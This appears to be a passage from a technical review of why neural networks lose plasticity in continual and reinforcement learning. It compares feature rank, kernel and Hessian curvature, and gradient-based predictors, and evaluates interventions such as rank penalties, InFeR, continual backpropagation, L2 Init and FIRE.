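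They conclude that none of these quantities alone explains the loss of plasticity. In their survey, Klein and colleagues similarly distinguish "pathologies", which result from or accompany lost plasticity, from "drivers", which cause it. They class low rank as a pathology and list changing targets and frequent updates among the drivers.

Chance may explain some of the reversals. Lyle and colleagues describe the correlations as weak and give no coefficients in the text. If the 128 agents were spread evenly over the six combinations of rewards and images, each combination would have about 21. Even if the true correlation between rank and plasticity were 0.2 in all six, at least one measured correlation would be negative about 70% of the time. So the test is better evidence that rank predicts plasticity poorly than that the correlation changes sign.

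### Later counterexamples

*Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning with Adaptive Linearity Injection* (Razavi Rohani, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared activation functions on five sequences of image tasks. One of them, CReLU, outputs both the positive and the negative part of each unit's input, so a unit outputs only zeros when its input is zero. The CReLU network had the highest rank in all five sequences, but when it learned CIFAR-100 five classes at a time, its accuracy fell almost to chance after about ten tasks. An ordinary ReLU network lost plasticity on tasks with random labels, although its rank did not fall steeply.

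These results are at best suggestive evidence against feature rank, because it is unclear whether the paper measured it. The paper labels its measure "Feature Rank (SRank)" but describes it as the effective rank of the network's weight matrices. A weight matrix can have many strong directions even if the inputs have only small components along them. CReLU also doubles the number of outputs in each layer, which raises the highest possible feature rank.

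*Representations Have Trajectories* gives a clearer example of confounding. It sorts 4,084 small networks, trained to reproduce a linear function, by the lowest stable rank among their layers at each checkpoint, and counts a network as successful if its training loss fell below 0.001.

| Rank during training | Networks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Stable rank always above 1.5 | 1,746 | 35.1% |
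| Stable rank fell to 1.5 or below, then recovered | 187 | 82.9% |
| Stable rank fell and stayed low | 1,045 | 41.0% |
| Stable and effective rank both collapsed to about 1 | 1,106 | 0.9% |

Networks whose rank stayed low succeeded slightly more often than those whose rank stayed high. But after adjustment for activation function, architecture, depth, optimiser and task rank, the low-rank networks had 71% lower odds of success. Their advantage in the raw comparison was due to these settings.

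Part of the reason may be that networks with sine activations hardly ever collapsed to a single direction but seldom learned. Among image classifiers, all 18 plain convolutional networks that kept a high stable rank on CIFAR-10 also failed to learn. They were 32-layer sine networks whose gradients had vanished, so their features stayed varied only because training had not changed them. Another network reached 90.35% accuracy with a stable rank as low as 1.05 in one layer. Its effective rank, computed from unsquared singular values, never fell below 10.

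The networks whose rank recovered did best, but this does not show that recovery helped them. The grouping depends partly on final rank, so successful learning may have caused the recovery.

The paper also tests whether features need a higher rank when the task has a higher rank, using 2,268 networks that learned linear functions of rank 1, 4, 16, 24, 32 or 64 (378 networks per rank). The lowest rank that a network reached had almost no correlation with the rank of its task, at 0.008 for stable rank (p = 0.72) and 0.004 for effective rank (p = 0.85).

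The test was not well suited to finding whether networks compress their features to fit the task, although its result seems to count against that idea. The median stable rank was between 1.0003 and 1.0008 for every task rank, so more than half of the networks had collapsed to one direction, and half of the networks had started from weight matrices of rank 1. The test also used the lowest rank at any layer or checkpoint, whereas compression concerns the features of a trained network. Each network saw only 32 training examples, so even a function of rank 64 produced a table of targets with a rank of at most 32. The result shows that a network's lowest rank need not reflect its task, but it provides little evidence about the features of networks that learned well.

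### Must a cause always correlate with its effect?

Lyle and colleagues' rule can reject a real cause if there are confounders. Suppose plasticity equals

R − 2W

where R is the rank and W is the size of the weights, both on a standard scale. If R and W vary independently in one game, agents with a higher rank will tend to have more plasticity. In another game, frequent rewards might raise both equally, so that W = R. Plasticity then equals −R, and agents with a higher rank have less of it. But in both games, raising the rank without changing the weights would increase plasticity.

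The rule would even exclude plasticity as a cause of good performance. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) trained agents to control three simulated bodies while adding random noise to their observations or actions. They tested how much of its error a critic network could remove in a fixed number of steps when its targets were its own predictions plus random changes. They did not measure rank.

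In the four-legged running task, agents whose critics stayed plastic tended to score higher. The trend was weaker for a walking humanoid, and the correlation was weakly negative for a two-legged runner, the easiest task. Bordne and Biedenkapp suggest that noise made this easiest task just hard enough to stop networks from settling early on simple behaviours. The negative correlation does not mean that an agent's ability to learn has no effect on its score.

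Bordne and Biedenkapp's results also suggest another possible confounder, unstable value estimates. The standard agent's estimates grew out of control for the four-legged body with the most observation noise. They consider such instability more damaging than a gradual loss of plasticity. Runaway values could ruin an agent's decisions and its features at the same time, which fits the link Gulcehre and colleagues drew between value errors and low rank.

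Defenders of rank can also make a weaker claim. Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022) concluded only that a sufficiently high feature rank appears to be necessary for progress, and a necessary condition need not correlate with success everywhere. Suppose a game requires features with at least 10 directions. Agents with ranks of 100 and 300 both meet this requirement, so any difference in their scores must have another cause. Rank predicts success only if some agents fall below 10. This could explain why Gulcehre and colleagues found a strong correlation for ReLU agents, whose rank often collapsed, and little or none for tanh agents, whose rank did not.

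But under this defence, rank loses most of its practical uses. Above the threshold, a higher rank would not identify a better agent, and a moderate fall would not be a warning. Nobody knows in advance where the threshold lies for a given task.

Agents whose rank fell to a single digit early in offline Q-learning still went on to learn complex behaviour, so they did not need a high rank to keep learning. An agent may need features that span more directions by the time it plays well, but that is a requirement for its current features, not for its ability to keep learning.

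### What a collapsed rank still identifies

Rank is most reliably linked to failure when it is very low. In Gulcehre and colleagues' experiments on small bsuite problems, agents played badly once their rank had fallen to 1, and by then all their ReLUs were dead. A layer with no active units gives every input the same features, so low rank and dead units are not rival explanations in this case.

*Representations Have Trajectories* found a similar pattern in networks trained without rewards. All 41 image classifiers whose stable and effective rank both collapsed to about 1 stayed at chance accuracy, and only 10 of the 1,106 collapsed networks in the synthetic experiments succeeded. The paper argues that features of rank 1 make chance accuracy inevitable, but a readout with bias terms can divide a single direction into ten intervals, one for each class. Features with a rank near 1 may instead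 fail because they hardly differ between inputs.

Such a collapse need not mean that the network has lost an ability it once had. The researchers trained each of the 2,268 networks from three random seeds, and all 2,846 runs that ended in collapse already had a stable rank of at most 1.05 after a single update.

Gulcehre and colleagues also tested whether rank could help choose between agents without letting them play. They trained ReLU agents with 12 learning rates and chose either the one with the highest rank or the one with the fewest dead units. Regret measures how far the chosen agent falls short of the best one, so lower is better:

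| Selection rule | Regret after 2 million steps | Regret after 20 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Highest 99% rank | 0.24 ± 0.12 | 0.40 ± 0.07 |
| Fewest dead units | 0.45 ± 0.11 | 0.25 ± 0.12 |

Rank was the better measure early in training, and the number of dead units was better after long training, when rank had collapsed at most learning rates. The uncertainties are large enough that chance could explain part of these differences. Gulcehre and colleagues recommend monitoring both measures in ReLU networks, but consider neither reliable for choosing agents when the activation function, the length of training or other settings also vary.

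## The case that curvature and gradients say more than features

The rank of the last layer's features and the number of dead units both describe a network's activations, but training changes the weights in every layer. A network whose last-layer features have collapsed may still learn quickly if small changes to its earlier weights would separate the inputs again. Some researchers therefore measure how a network's outputs or errors respond to changes in all the weights.

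### The neural tangent kernel

For a network with a single output f(x), the gradient ∇f(x) lists how much the output changes when each weight changes slightly. The neural tangent kernel, K, is the table of dot products between these gradients, with one row and one column per input:

K_ij = ∇f(x_i) · ∇f(x_j)

A large entry means that a training step that raises the output for one input also raises it for the other. Let r be the vector of errors on all the inputs. For gradient descent with tiny steps on half the squared error, Fan and Wang (2020), in *Spectra of the Conjugate Kernel and Neural Tangent Kernel*, give the rule

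dr/dt = −Kr

The error along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue λ therefore shrinks at rate λ, and does not shrink if λ = 0. This holds at each moment, even though K changes during training.

Every weight belongs to one layer, so each dot product is a sum over layers. The gradient for the final weights is just the input's feature vector, which makes their contribution ΦΦᵀ, the table of dot products between feature vectors (the Gram matrix of the features). With L earlier layers,

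K = ΦΦᵀ + K_1 + … + K_L

where K_l holds the dot products between the gradients for the weights of layer l. Each term is a table of dot products, so it has no negative eigenvalues (it is positive semidefinite). Adding such a matrix cannot lower any eigenvalue. The kernel's algebraic rank is therefore at least the rank of Φ, and it can be much higher. Soft ranks have no such guarantee, because one added direction might dominate the rest.

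Take a network with 100 hidden ReLU units and 100 inputs of length 1 at right angles to one another, where each input activates a different pixel. If every weight into the hidden layer is 0.1, all the inputs have identical features and Φ has rank 1. But the gradient for a hidden unit's incoming weights is the input multiplied by the unit's output weight. If the squared output weights sum to 1, the hidden layer adds an identity matrix to the kernel:

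K = J + I

where J is a table of ones. The eigenvalues are 101 once and 1 ninety-nine times, so the kernel has full rank. Training all the layers would reduce the error in every direction, although 101 times more slowly in 99 of them. If the output weights were all zero, the identity matrix would disappear and the kernel would have rank 1, like the features.

### Directions of curvature

Another way to look beyond the last layer is to study the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which has one row and one column per weight. Its eigenvalues measure curvature, or how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the weights move in a given direction.

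For squared error, the main part of the Hessian has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the kernel, up to a constant factor. Let J now be the matrix whose rows are the gradients of the outputs. The kernel is JJᵀ, and this part of the Hessian, called the Gauss–Newton matrix, is proportional to JᵀJ. A small step along a direction with no Gauss–Newton curvature leaves every output almost unchanged, so it can barely reduce the error.

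Lewandowski, Tanaka and colleagues (2023), in *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity*, propose that networks lose plasticity because they lose directions of curvature. They first looked for counterexamples to other explanations. Their networks memorised labels that changed at random every 200 epochs for 1,280 images of handwritten digits. The error at the end of each task rose over time in networks with ReLUs and in networks with leaky ReLUs, which shrink negative inputs instead of setting them to zero. The error stayed low with tanh units and in a network with no activation function.

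| Proposed explanation | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| Updates become too small | leaky ReLU network lost plasticity while its updates grew |
| Weights become too large | network with no activation function kept its plasticity while its weights grew |
| Feature rank falls | tanh network's rank dropped while its error stayed constant |

The tanh result shows that a fall in rank need not raise the final error. But 200 epochs is ample training time, so the fall could have slowed learning without affecting the final error.

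When Lewandowski and colleagues continued the experiment for more tasks, the tanh network did lose plasticity. Its feature rank stayed constant while the rank of its Hessian fell. Feature rank had earlier fallen in the same kind of network without any loss of plasticity, so it failed to track plasticity in both cases.

They measured the 99% rank of the Hessian at the start of each task, when the labels had changed but the weights had not. The timing matters because new labels change the loss, and with it the curvature, even if the weights stay the same. A full Hessian is too large to compute for most networks, so they approximated it with

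g_1g_1ᵀ + … + g_Mg_Mᵀ

where g_i is the gradient of the loss on example i. They checked this on a network small enough for an exact calculation. The approximation was accurate during the first few tasks and somewhat worse later, but it still followed the overall trend.

The number of curvature directions also tended to fall as networks lost plasticity on four larger benchmarks: permuted digits, digits with random labels, CIFAR-10 with random labels, and pairs of ImageNet classes. Curvature has tracked plasticity loss more consistently than feature rank has, but this is still a correlation. Lewandowski and colleagues write that it is unclear what makes networks lose curvature.

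### Too few fast directions for a new task

*Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* gives an argument for why a network with few curvature directions would fail. The argument concerns the Hessian of the new task's loss, computed with the weights left over from the previous task. In one network trained on Continual ImageNet, this Hessian had many positive eigenvalues at task 50, but by task 300 only a few were clearly different from zero.

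The argument uses a simplified ReLU network in which only the first layer learns and each unit's on-or-off pattern is fixed. After N steps of size η, the error along a kernel direction with eigenvalue λ is (1 − ηλ)^N times its original size. To shrink it to a fraction γ, λ must be at least about

ln(1/γ) / (ηN)

With 1,000 steps of size 0.01, halving the error along a direction requires an eigenvalue of about 0.07, and cutting it to a thousandth requires about 0.7. The paper calls directions above the chosen threshold fast and the others slow. If too much of the error on a new task lies in slow directions, the network cannot learn the task in the available steps.

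The number of fast directions doesn't determine whether this happens, because a few are enough if they contain most of the error. The choice of γ also matters. The paper's experiment uses γ = 0.001, for which the theorem guarantees only that at least a thousandth of the error in the slow directions remains. A slow direction just below the threshold would be almost completely learned.

The experiment trained the simplified network on digits with permuted pixels, and accuracy fell along with the number of fast directions. Permuting the pixels does not change the dot products between images, and the paper proves that it leaves the kernel of an infinitely wide network unchanged. The kernel of the simplified network also stays fixed during training. The collapse must therefore come mainly from the classification loss, which gives each example a weight in the Hessian. With two classes, this weight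 is

p(1 − p)

where p is the predicted probability of one class. If the network assigns a probability of 0.999 to the wrong class, the weight is only 0.001, but the error signal is 0.999, close to its maximum. Curvature can therefore vanish because a network is confidently wrong, even when its gradients are large enough for it to learn.

In ordinary networks on Continual ImageNet, a larger share of Hessian eigenvalues above 0.03 at the start of a task was associated with higher accuracy at the end. The paper describes its claim that spectral collapse drives the loss of plasticity as empirical.

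The paper also links feature rank to curvature. A common approximation treats a layer's part of the Hessian as the Kronecker product of two matrices, one built from the features entering the layer and the other from the error signals returning to it. The rank of this product is the two ranks multiplied together. If the features have rank 50 and the error signals rank 10, the layer has 500 directions of nonzero curvature, and halving the feature rank leaves 250. The paper uses this relation to justify penalizing low effective rank during training. The approximation assumes that features and error signals are statistically independent, which is not generally true in nonlinear networks.

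### Several independent causes

Different kinds of damage to a network may all alter the curvature of its loss. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, argue that several mechanisms can each make a network harder to train, so preventing one does not protect it from the others.

Sudden label changes are one cause of dead units. After the change, the network is confident in many wrong answers, and its first updates mainly reduce that confidence, partly by shrinking the features. This lowers the inputs of many ReLUs for every image at once. The Adam optimiser makes these updates too large because it scales them using the sizes of gradients from the old task, and many units die within a handful of steps. Resetting Adam's stored gradient statistics at the task change roughly halved the number of dead units. Changing the labels gradually,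 1% at a time, barely affected the network, even though the total number of changes was the same.

Units can also become linear. A ReLU whose input is always positive passes it on unchanged, so it adds nothing that a linear network could not do. A count of dormant units would not reveal this, because the unit is still active and transmits gradients. If every unit is either linear or dead, and the network has no bias terms, the rank of the kernel cannot exceed the rank of the table of inputs. For images with 784 pixels, that rank is at most 784, however many weights the network has.

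Growing weights are another cause of the damage. They tend to make the loss surface more sharply curved, and they can grow at different rates in different layers, so one step size no longer suits every layer. In networks without normalisation layers, which keep activations at a standard scale, the weights grew quickly and then stopped growing because units had saturated. Weight size therefore does not rise steadily with the damage, even where it contributes to it.

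The last cause is a large average target, which can do harm even if the task never changes. Lyle and colleagues trained networks to fit random numbers with a constant added, then gave them new random targets. The larger the constant, the worse the networks learned the second task. Increasing the spread of the targets without changing their average did not have this effect. Large average targets arise in reinforcement learning. For example, if an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 earns a reward of 1 at every step, the value of each state is 100.

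In networks without normalisation, the largest singular value of the features was around 1,000 when the targets averaged zero and around 100 million when they averaged 100. The networks stored the targets' average in one very strong feature direction, nearly the same for every input, although they could have stored it in the bias of the output layer. This direction slows learning along all the others. Centring the features would remove most of it, and so remove the evidence of the problem.

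Networks that lost plasticity in these different ways ended up with similar kernels. Their gradients for different inputs had become more alike, so a training step on one input also changed the outputs for many others. Lyle and colleagues therefore suggest the kernel as a diagnostic, but their evidence is a visual comparison of three damaged networks, using 64 inputs for each.

### Predicting plasticity from gradients

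A diagnostic is most useful if it can predict how well a network will learn a new task. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, from May 2026, proves that high feature rank and high kernel rank do not guarantee any learning.

The proof uses a two-layer ReLU network with orthogonal inputs, say 100 of them. Each of the first 98 activates its own hidden unit, and the last two activate none. The effective rank of the features is therefore 98 out of 100. The output weights are all zero, so the kernel is the Gram matrix of the features and its rank is also 98. The new task requires an output of 1 for one of the last two inputs, −1 for the other, and 0 for all the rest. The gradient for every weight is exactly zero, so the network never improves, whatever the learning rate. A sufficiently wide network with random hidden weights would, with high probability, remove most of the error in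 one step.

A second construction does the same for classification. The features vary in every direction except the one that separates the two classes, and the gradient averaged over the whole dataset is zero. Gradients on small batches are nonzero, so ordinary training might escape this point.

These examples show that high rank is not sufficient for learning, but its defenders had not claimed that it was. The examples do not show that low rank is harmless. Both networks also lack exactly the directions that their new task needs, and no measure that ignores the labels could detect this.

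The paper therefore proposes a measure that uses labels, called optimization readiness. Let L be the loss on the new task, g its gradient over all the data, and ĝ the gradient on a small random batch. The measure is

(|g|² / L) × (|g|² / average of |ĝ|²)

The first factor is the strength of the gradient relative to the loss. The second is the gradient's reliability, which is 1 if every batch gives the same gradient and near 0 if the gradients differ greatly from batch to batch. With a suitable step size, the share of the loss removed in one step is on average at least a constant times the product of these two factors. The constant depends on how sharply the loss curves.

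The experiments saved networks at regular intervals during long sequences of tasks. The table shows how often each measure correctly predicted which of two saved networks would reduce more of its loss on a held-out task. "Regression" is a task with slowly changing inputs. Each rank except the effective rank is the smallest number of directions that hold 99% of the sum of squared singular values.

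| Measure | Regression, 1 step | Regression, 100 steps | Permuted digits, 1 step | Permuted digits, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimization readiness | 98.7% | 97.7% | 90.6% | 89.9% |
| Effective rank of features (unsquared) | 69.8% | 70.4% | 85.8% | 87.3% |
| Rank of features | 68.9% | 69.4% | 82.8% | 84.4% |
| Rank of kernel | 76.5% | 77.9% | not measured | not measured |
| Rank of Hessian | 73.4% | 74.6% | 82.1% | 71.7% |
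| Share of active units | 67.1% | 67.9% | 34.6% | 39.1% |

On the permuted digits, the effective rank of the features predicted learning better than the rank of the Hessian did, and after 100 steps it was almost as good as optimization readiness. But the comparison with the Hessian is uneven, because the paper estimated the Hessian's rank from 128 examples and the feature rank from 10,000. Ties also count as errors, which penalises measures with few possible values. This matters in the regression networks, where the last hidden layer has only five units.

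Optimization readiness has an advantage in predicting one-step learning because it comes close to measuring it directly. For a small step size η, one step removes a share of the loss approximately equal to η|g|²/L, which is the measure's first factor times a constant. In a further test on images of clothing, the squared size of the gradient alone was right 96.5% of the time, compared with 97.1% for the full measure and 88.9% for effective rank. Even a 100-step test is short compared with the 2,000 steps that Lyle and colleagues used to measure plasticity in 2023.

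### What each measure costs

Computing feature rank takes one forward pass and the singular values of a fairly small matrix. With 5,000 inputs and 512 units, Φ has about 2.6 million entries. For a network with 10 million weights and a single output, the gradients used to compute the kernel fill a table of 50 billion numbers, or 200 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. Processing the table in blocks saves memory but still requires a separate gradient for each output on each input. The full Hessian would have 100 trillion entries.

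Researchers therefore use small samples, such as 64 inputs for a kernel or 128 gradients for an approximate Hessian. Small samples put an upper limit on the measured rank and also lower it, as they do for features.

Optimization readiness takes much less computation than the kernel or the Hessian because it needs only average gradients, which ordinary training already computes. The paper computed it from one gradient over 10,000 examples and 128 gradients over batches of four. With far less data, optimization readiness became less accurate on the permuted digits, sometimes less accurate than feature rank computed from the full set. It also needs labels for the new task, whereas feature rank needs only inputs, so researchers can monitor feature rank before they know what the network will have to learn next.

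### Where these measures fail

A falling kernel rank can accompany successful learning. In *Beyond Scaling Curves*, Nikolaou, Krippendorf and colleagues (2025) tracked the effective rank of the kernel, computed from its eigenvalues, while networks trained on three standard image datasets. The rank fell during much of training, even as the networks improved. Giving a small network more training data lowered both its test loss and the final effective rank of its kernel. Nikolaou and colleagues suggest that a small network does best by discarding the less useful directions. Widening the network, however, generally raised the kernel's effective rank as the test loss fell. A low kernel rank, like a low feature rank, can therefore be read as a sign of either compression or damage.

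Baveja, Lewandowski and Schmidt (2025), in *A Unified Noise-Curvature View of Loss of Trainability*, found that Hessian rank alone does not reliably predict when a network will stop learning, although Lewandowski had earlier proposed it as a consistent explanation for this. The largest Hessian eigenvalue, the size of the weights and the size of the gradients were also unreliable on their own.

Baveja and colleagues combine gradient noise with curvature volatility to limit the step size in each layer. Keeping steps below this limit prevented loss of trainability in their experiments. Some networks may therefore seem unable to learn only because their training steps are too large for their current gradients and curvature.

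## Whether raising the rank restores learning

Raising the rank should help a network learn if low rank is what stops it, but some ways of raising it should make no difference if low rank is only a symptom. Most of the several methods researchers have tried also change the size of the weights, the number of dead units or the curvature of the loss, so when one improves learning, the higher rank may not be the reason. Failures can be more informative, because if the rank rises and learning doesn't improve, the problem probably wasn't a lack of feature directions.

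### A penalty on the singular values

Kumar and colleagues tried to prevent the fall in rank that they had found in bootstrapped agents. Because the 99% rank changes only in whole steps, they instead penalised the gap between the largest and smallest singular values of the features in each batch:

penalty = σ_max² − σ_min²

They multiplied this by 0.001 and added it to the usual loss. In the gridworld, the 99% rank then declined gradually and levelled off instead of collapsing, and the agent performed better. On Atari games, the penalty generally raised the rank of agents trained on recorded data. Its effect on scores varied:

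| Agent | Source of data | Median change in score |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 5% of a recorded dataset | +74.5% |
| CQL, an algorithm designed for recorded data | 5% of a recorded dataset | +14.1% |
| Rainbow | the agent's own play | +20.6% |
| DQN | the agent's own play | −11.5% |

With recorded data, DQN improved in all 16 games and CQL in 11 of them. This is good evidence that changing the features' singular values can help an agent, but weaker evidence about rank, because the penalty can fall without any change in rank. The running example has one singular value of 10 and 99 of 1, so its penalty is 99. Halving every activation reduces the penalty to 24.75 and leaves all the ratio measures unchanged. Halving only the strongest direction reduces the penalty to 24 and raises the stable rank from 1.99 to 4.96, but the 99% rank stays at 99.

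The penalty also does little for weak directions. The derivative of σ² is 2σ, so a direction of strength 0.01 gets a push 1,000 times weaker than the pull on one of strength 10. In practice the penalty mostly shrinks the strongest direction, which in uncentred ReLU features is largely the average activation. Shrinking that direction could help for reasons other than rank. It lets gradient descent take larger steps, and it may keep value estimates from growing out of control, since an agent's values are its features multiplied by its final weights. Kumar and colleagues write that the penalty addresses a symptom and not the root cause.

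### Holding on to the initial features

In their 2022 paper, Lyle and colleagues took a different approach, which they call initial feature regularisation (InFeR). They add k extra linear outputs to the feature layer and record what these outputs would have been before training. The penalty for an input x is

Σ (g_i(x; θ) − β g_i(x; θ0))²

where g_i is the i-th extra output, θ the current weights, θ0 the initial weights and β a scaling factor. They used ten extra outputs and a β of 100. The features must therefore keep supporting ten random functions of the input, which they could not do if they were the same for every input. Ten directions are enough to satisfy the penalty, however, so it gives no direct reason for a rank of 100 or 300.

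InFeR improved Rainbow's overall results on 57 Atari games, mostly in games where Rainbow plays far worse than humans. The clearest case was Montezuma's Revenge. Double DQN, a simpler agent that explores only by taking occasional random actions, never scored in this game without InFeR. With InFeR, it overtook ordinary Rainbow in the last 40 million frames of training.

The method also tended to raise feature rank throughout training. Part of that rise could come from scale alone, because with a β of 100 the network has to produce outputs a hundred times larger than its original ones. It can do this partly by making its features larger, which is enough to raise feature rank.

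Higher rank did not always mean faster learning. InFeR slowed progress in some games, including Asteroids and Jamesbond. When Lyle and colleagues doubled the width of the feature layer, InFeR's disadvantage in such games shrank, disappeared or reversed. They suggest that InFeR's penalty had been using flexibility that the narrower layer needed to learn the game.

Another of their experiments comes close to isolating the effect of rank. They attached the outputs of a randomly initialised network to Rainbow's learned features and trained the final layer on both. Adding columns cannot lower the algebraic rank of a feature matrix, and would raise it substantially if the learned features had collapsed. Yet the agents scored about the same as ordinary Rainbow. This is evidence against the simplest form of the readout argument, that an agent fails because its final layer has too few directions to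 work with. But the random features may have contained little that helps to predict rewards, and the experiment did not test whether raising the rank of the learned features themselves would have helped. Lyle and colleagues conclude that InFeR works by changing how the entire network learns.

### Maximising effective rank

The method in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* acts on rank most directly. It minimises

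task loss + λ|θ|² − β · erank

where |θ|² is the sum of the squared weights. The paper writes the last term using covariance matrices, but its algorithm computes effective rank from the features themselves, with unsquared singular values, and averages it over layers. The algorithm trains on the task as usual while storing recent features, and at regular intervals takes a separate step that raises their effective rank.

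This term affects the spectrum very differently from Kumar and colleagues' penalty. If S is the sum of the singular values, q_i the share of direction i, and H the entropy of the shares, then

d(ln erank)/dσ_i = (−ln q_i − H) / S

The term therefore strengthens every direction whose share is below 1/erank and weakens the others. In the running example the effective rank is 88.2, so the threshold is 1.13%. The strong direction has a share of 9.2% and shrinks, while the weak ones have 0.92% each and grow. The term pushes hardest on the weakest directions, which may be only noise.

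The paper tested the two parts of the method separately and together. Here is whether each version kept its plasticity:

| Training | Permuted digits | Continual ImageNet | CIFAR-100, five classes at a time | Ant, changing friction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | no | no | no | no |
| Rank term only | no | no | no | no |
| Weight decay only | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Both | yes | yes | yes | yes |

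The rank term failed on its own in all four tests. This is the closest these experiments come to an ablation of rank, but the comparison is not entirely fair because the researchers tuned each version separately. On every test except the permuted digits, the version with only the rank term used rank steps ten times smaller than the combined version did, so it may have raised the rank less. The results also varied between runs, and in one run on Continual ImageNet the rank term preserved plasticity without weight decay.

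On the permuted digits, the tuned settings happen to match across versions. All four used a learning rate of 0.01, both versions with the rank term used rank steps of 0.001, and both with weight decay used a strength of 0.001. Weight decay accounted for nearly all the benefit. Accuracy fell by only about 1% with weight decay alone, and adding the rank term mainly improved accuracy early on, before networks usually start to lose plasticity.

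Continual ImageNet is better evidence for rank, because weight decay failed there without the rank term. The rank term probably contributed to the success of the version that combined the two. That version used a higher learning rate, but the search for the best settings with weight decay alone also tried that rate, and a lower one did better. However, the combined version also kept many more directions of curvature than ordinary training, and the rank term's benefit could have come through them.

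The paper includes weight decay partly because a penalty of λ|θ|² adds 2λ to every eigenvalue of the Hessian, which can keep directions of curvature from disappearing. Weight decay more plausibly helps by keeping the weights small. The added curvature comes from the penalty and not from the task, so moving along a direction that has only this curvature brings the weights closer to zero but does not reduce the error on new data.

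The paper also reports the opposite intervention, in which starting its simplified ReLU network with low-rank features made the loss of plasticity worse. This supports a causal role for rank, but an ordinary network has more ways to recover from a low-rank start because its units can change their on-or-off patterns during training.

### Replacing little-used units

Other methods affect rank without aiming at it. Dohare and colleagues proposed continual backpropagation, which replaces a few units at a time while training continues. It gives each unit a score, which is a running average of

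|activation| × (sum of the sizes of its outgoing weights)

A unit scores low if it is seldom active or has little effect on later layers. The method gives the lowest-scoring units new random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero, so that a new unit does not affect the output until training changes those outgoing weights. The method exempts new units from replacement for a set number of steps.

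Replacement is slow. For the permuted digits, the best setting in the spectral collapse paper replaced one unit in a million per step. In a layer of 1,000 units, that is one unit every 1,000 steps, or about 60 per task.

Dohare and colleagues found that their method preserved plasticity over thousands of tasks, with few dormant units and a higher 99% rank than ordinary training. The higher rank could be a by-product, since replacing a dead unit both adds a direction to the features and restores a unit that can learn. The method would do less for a layer whose rank is low because its units are copies of one another, since it keeps copies that score well because they are active and have large outgoing weights.

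Later results are mixed. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* found that continual backpropagation kept plasticity and a wide range of curvature on permuted digits and Continual ImageNet, but lost plasticity on CIFAR-100. Its CIFAR-100 experiment left out the random image alterations and learning-rate reductions that Dohare and colleagues had used. The ant experiment combined continual backpropagation with weight decay, so its success can't be credited to unit replacement alone. Han, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FIRE*, also report poor results for three methods that reset individual units, including continual backpropagation. They tested accuracy on new images, and cite earlier evidence that preserving a network's ability to fit its training data does little to improve that accuracy.

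### Pulling weights back to their initial values

A simpler idea is to penalise the distance between the current weights W and the initial weights W0:

λ|W − W0|²

L2 Init pulls the weights towards their initial values, W0, on the reasoning that a network is most plastic when it is new. Weight decay differs only in pulling them towards zero, but this difference can matter a great deal for dead units.

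A dead ReLU unit gets no gradient from the task, so only the penalty moves its incoming weights and bias. Weight decay shrinks them all by the same proportion. If the layer below stays the same, the unit's input moves toward zero but stays negative, and the unit stays dead. L2 Init gradually pulls the weights and bias back to their initial values, where the unit was probably active on some inputs. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a λ of 0.001, each step removes 0.002% of the remaining distance, so after 100,000 steps about 14% of the original distance is left.

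Reviving units in this way would usually also raise the rank, but it limits how large the weights can grow and how far every layer can move. Han and colleagues found that L2 Init learned more slowly than their own method on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. Its constant pull towards the initial weights also resists changes that the current task needs.

### Limiting how fast features change

Moalla and colleagues tested a feature penalty for PPO, the algorithm in which they had seen actors' features collapse. For each state, the penalty is

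|z(s) − z_old(s)|²

where z(s) holds the feature layer's current pre-activations and z_old(s) holds their values when the agent collected the batch. The formula contains no measure of rank. It discourages large changes during the repeated passes over one batch, when PPO's usual safeguard can fail.

In their experiments, the penalty slowed the growth of the pre-activations and reduced the collapse in performance. Since growing pre-activations can kill units, the penalty could preserve rank indirectly. It also reduces output variability, which is how much an update changes the network's outputs for states it did not target. Lower variability could help an agent even if its rank stayed the same, because PPO relies on small changes to the policy. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* cites work that connects output variability with rank collapse, but argues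 that learning can fail even when the outputs are stable.

### FIRE

Han and colleagues change the weights just once, between one dataset and the next. Their method, FIRE, looks for weights that are as close as possible to the old ones but whose columns all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. For a weight matrix W with independent columns, the solution is

W(WᵀW)^(−1/2)

The exact solution keeps the directions of W and sets all its singular values to 1. To save time, FIRE approximates this solution by scaling W down and then repeatedly replacing each singular value s with 1.5s − 0.5s³. A value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 1.00.

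One of their theorems connects such weights with the 99% rank of the features. Let ε be the square root of |WᵀW − I|², which measures how far W is from this ideal. If ε is below 1, the singular values of W lie between √(1 − ε) and √(1 + ε). Suppose the layer's inputs vary equally in all directions and it has no activation function. The strongest feature direction is then at most ρ = √((1 + ε)/(1 − ε)) times as strong as the weakest. The spectrum with the lowest 99% rank that this allows has some directions at the maximum strength and the rest at the minimum, which gives

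99% rank ≥ 0.99d / (0.01ρ + 0.99)

for a layer with d directions. With 512 directions, the guaranteed rank is 507 when ε is 0 and still 449 when ε is 0.99.

The theorem's conditions are demanding, though. If every squared singular value of W differs from 1 by 5%, then |WᵀW − I|² is 512 × 0.05² = 1.28, and the theorem guarantees nothing. Even when WᵀW = I, the guaranteed rank falls to 255 if the inputs have 10,000 times as much variance in their strongest direction as in their weakest. A ReLU then changes the features, so the theorem does not establish that FIRE gives a real network a high rank.

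FIRE can't isolate rank either, because moving the weights towards the ideal also improves the guarantees for curvature and dormancy. Two of Han and colleagues' other theorems show that the same ε limits the sharpest curvature of the loss and the difference in activity between units. For inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution, a value of |WᵀW − I|² below 0.9975 rules out dormant units at the usual threshold.

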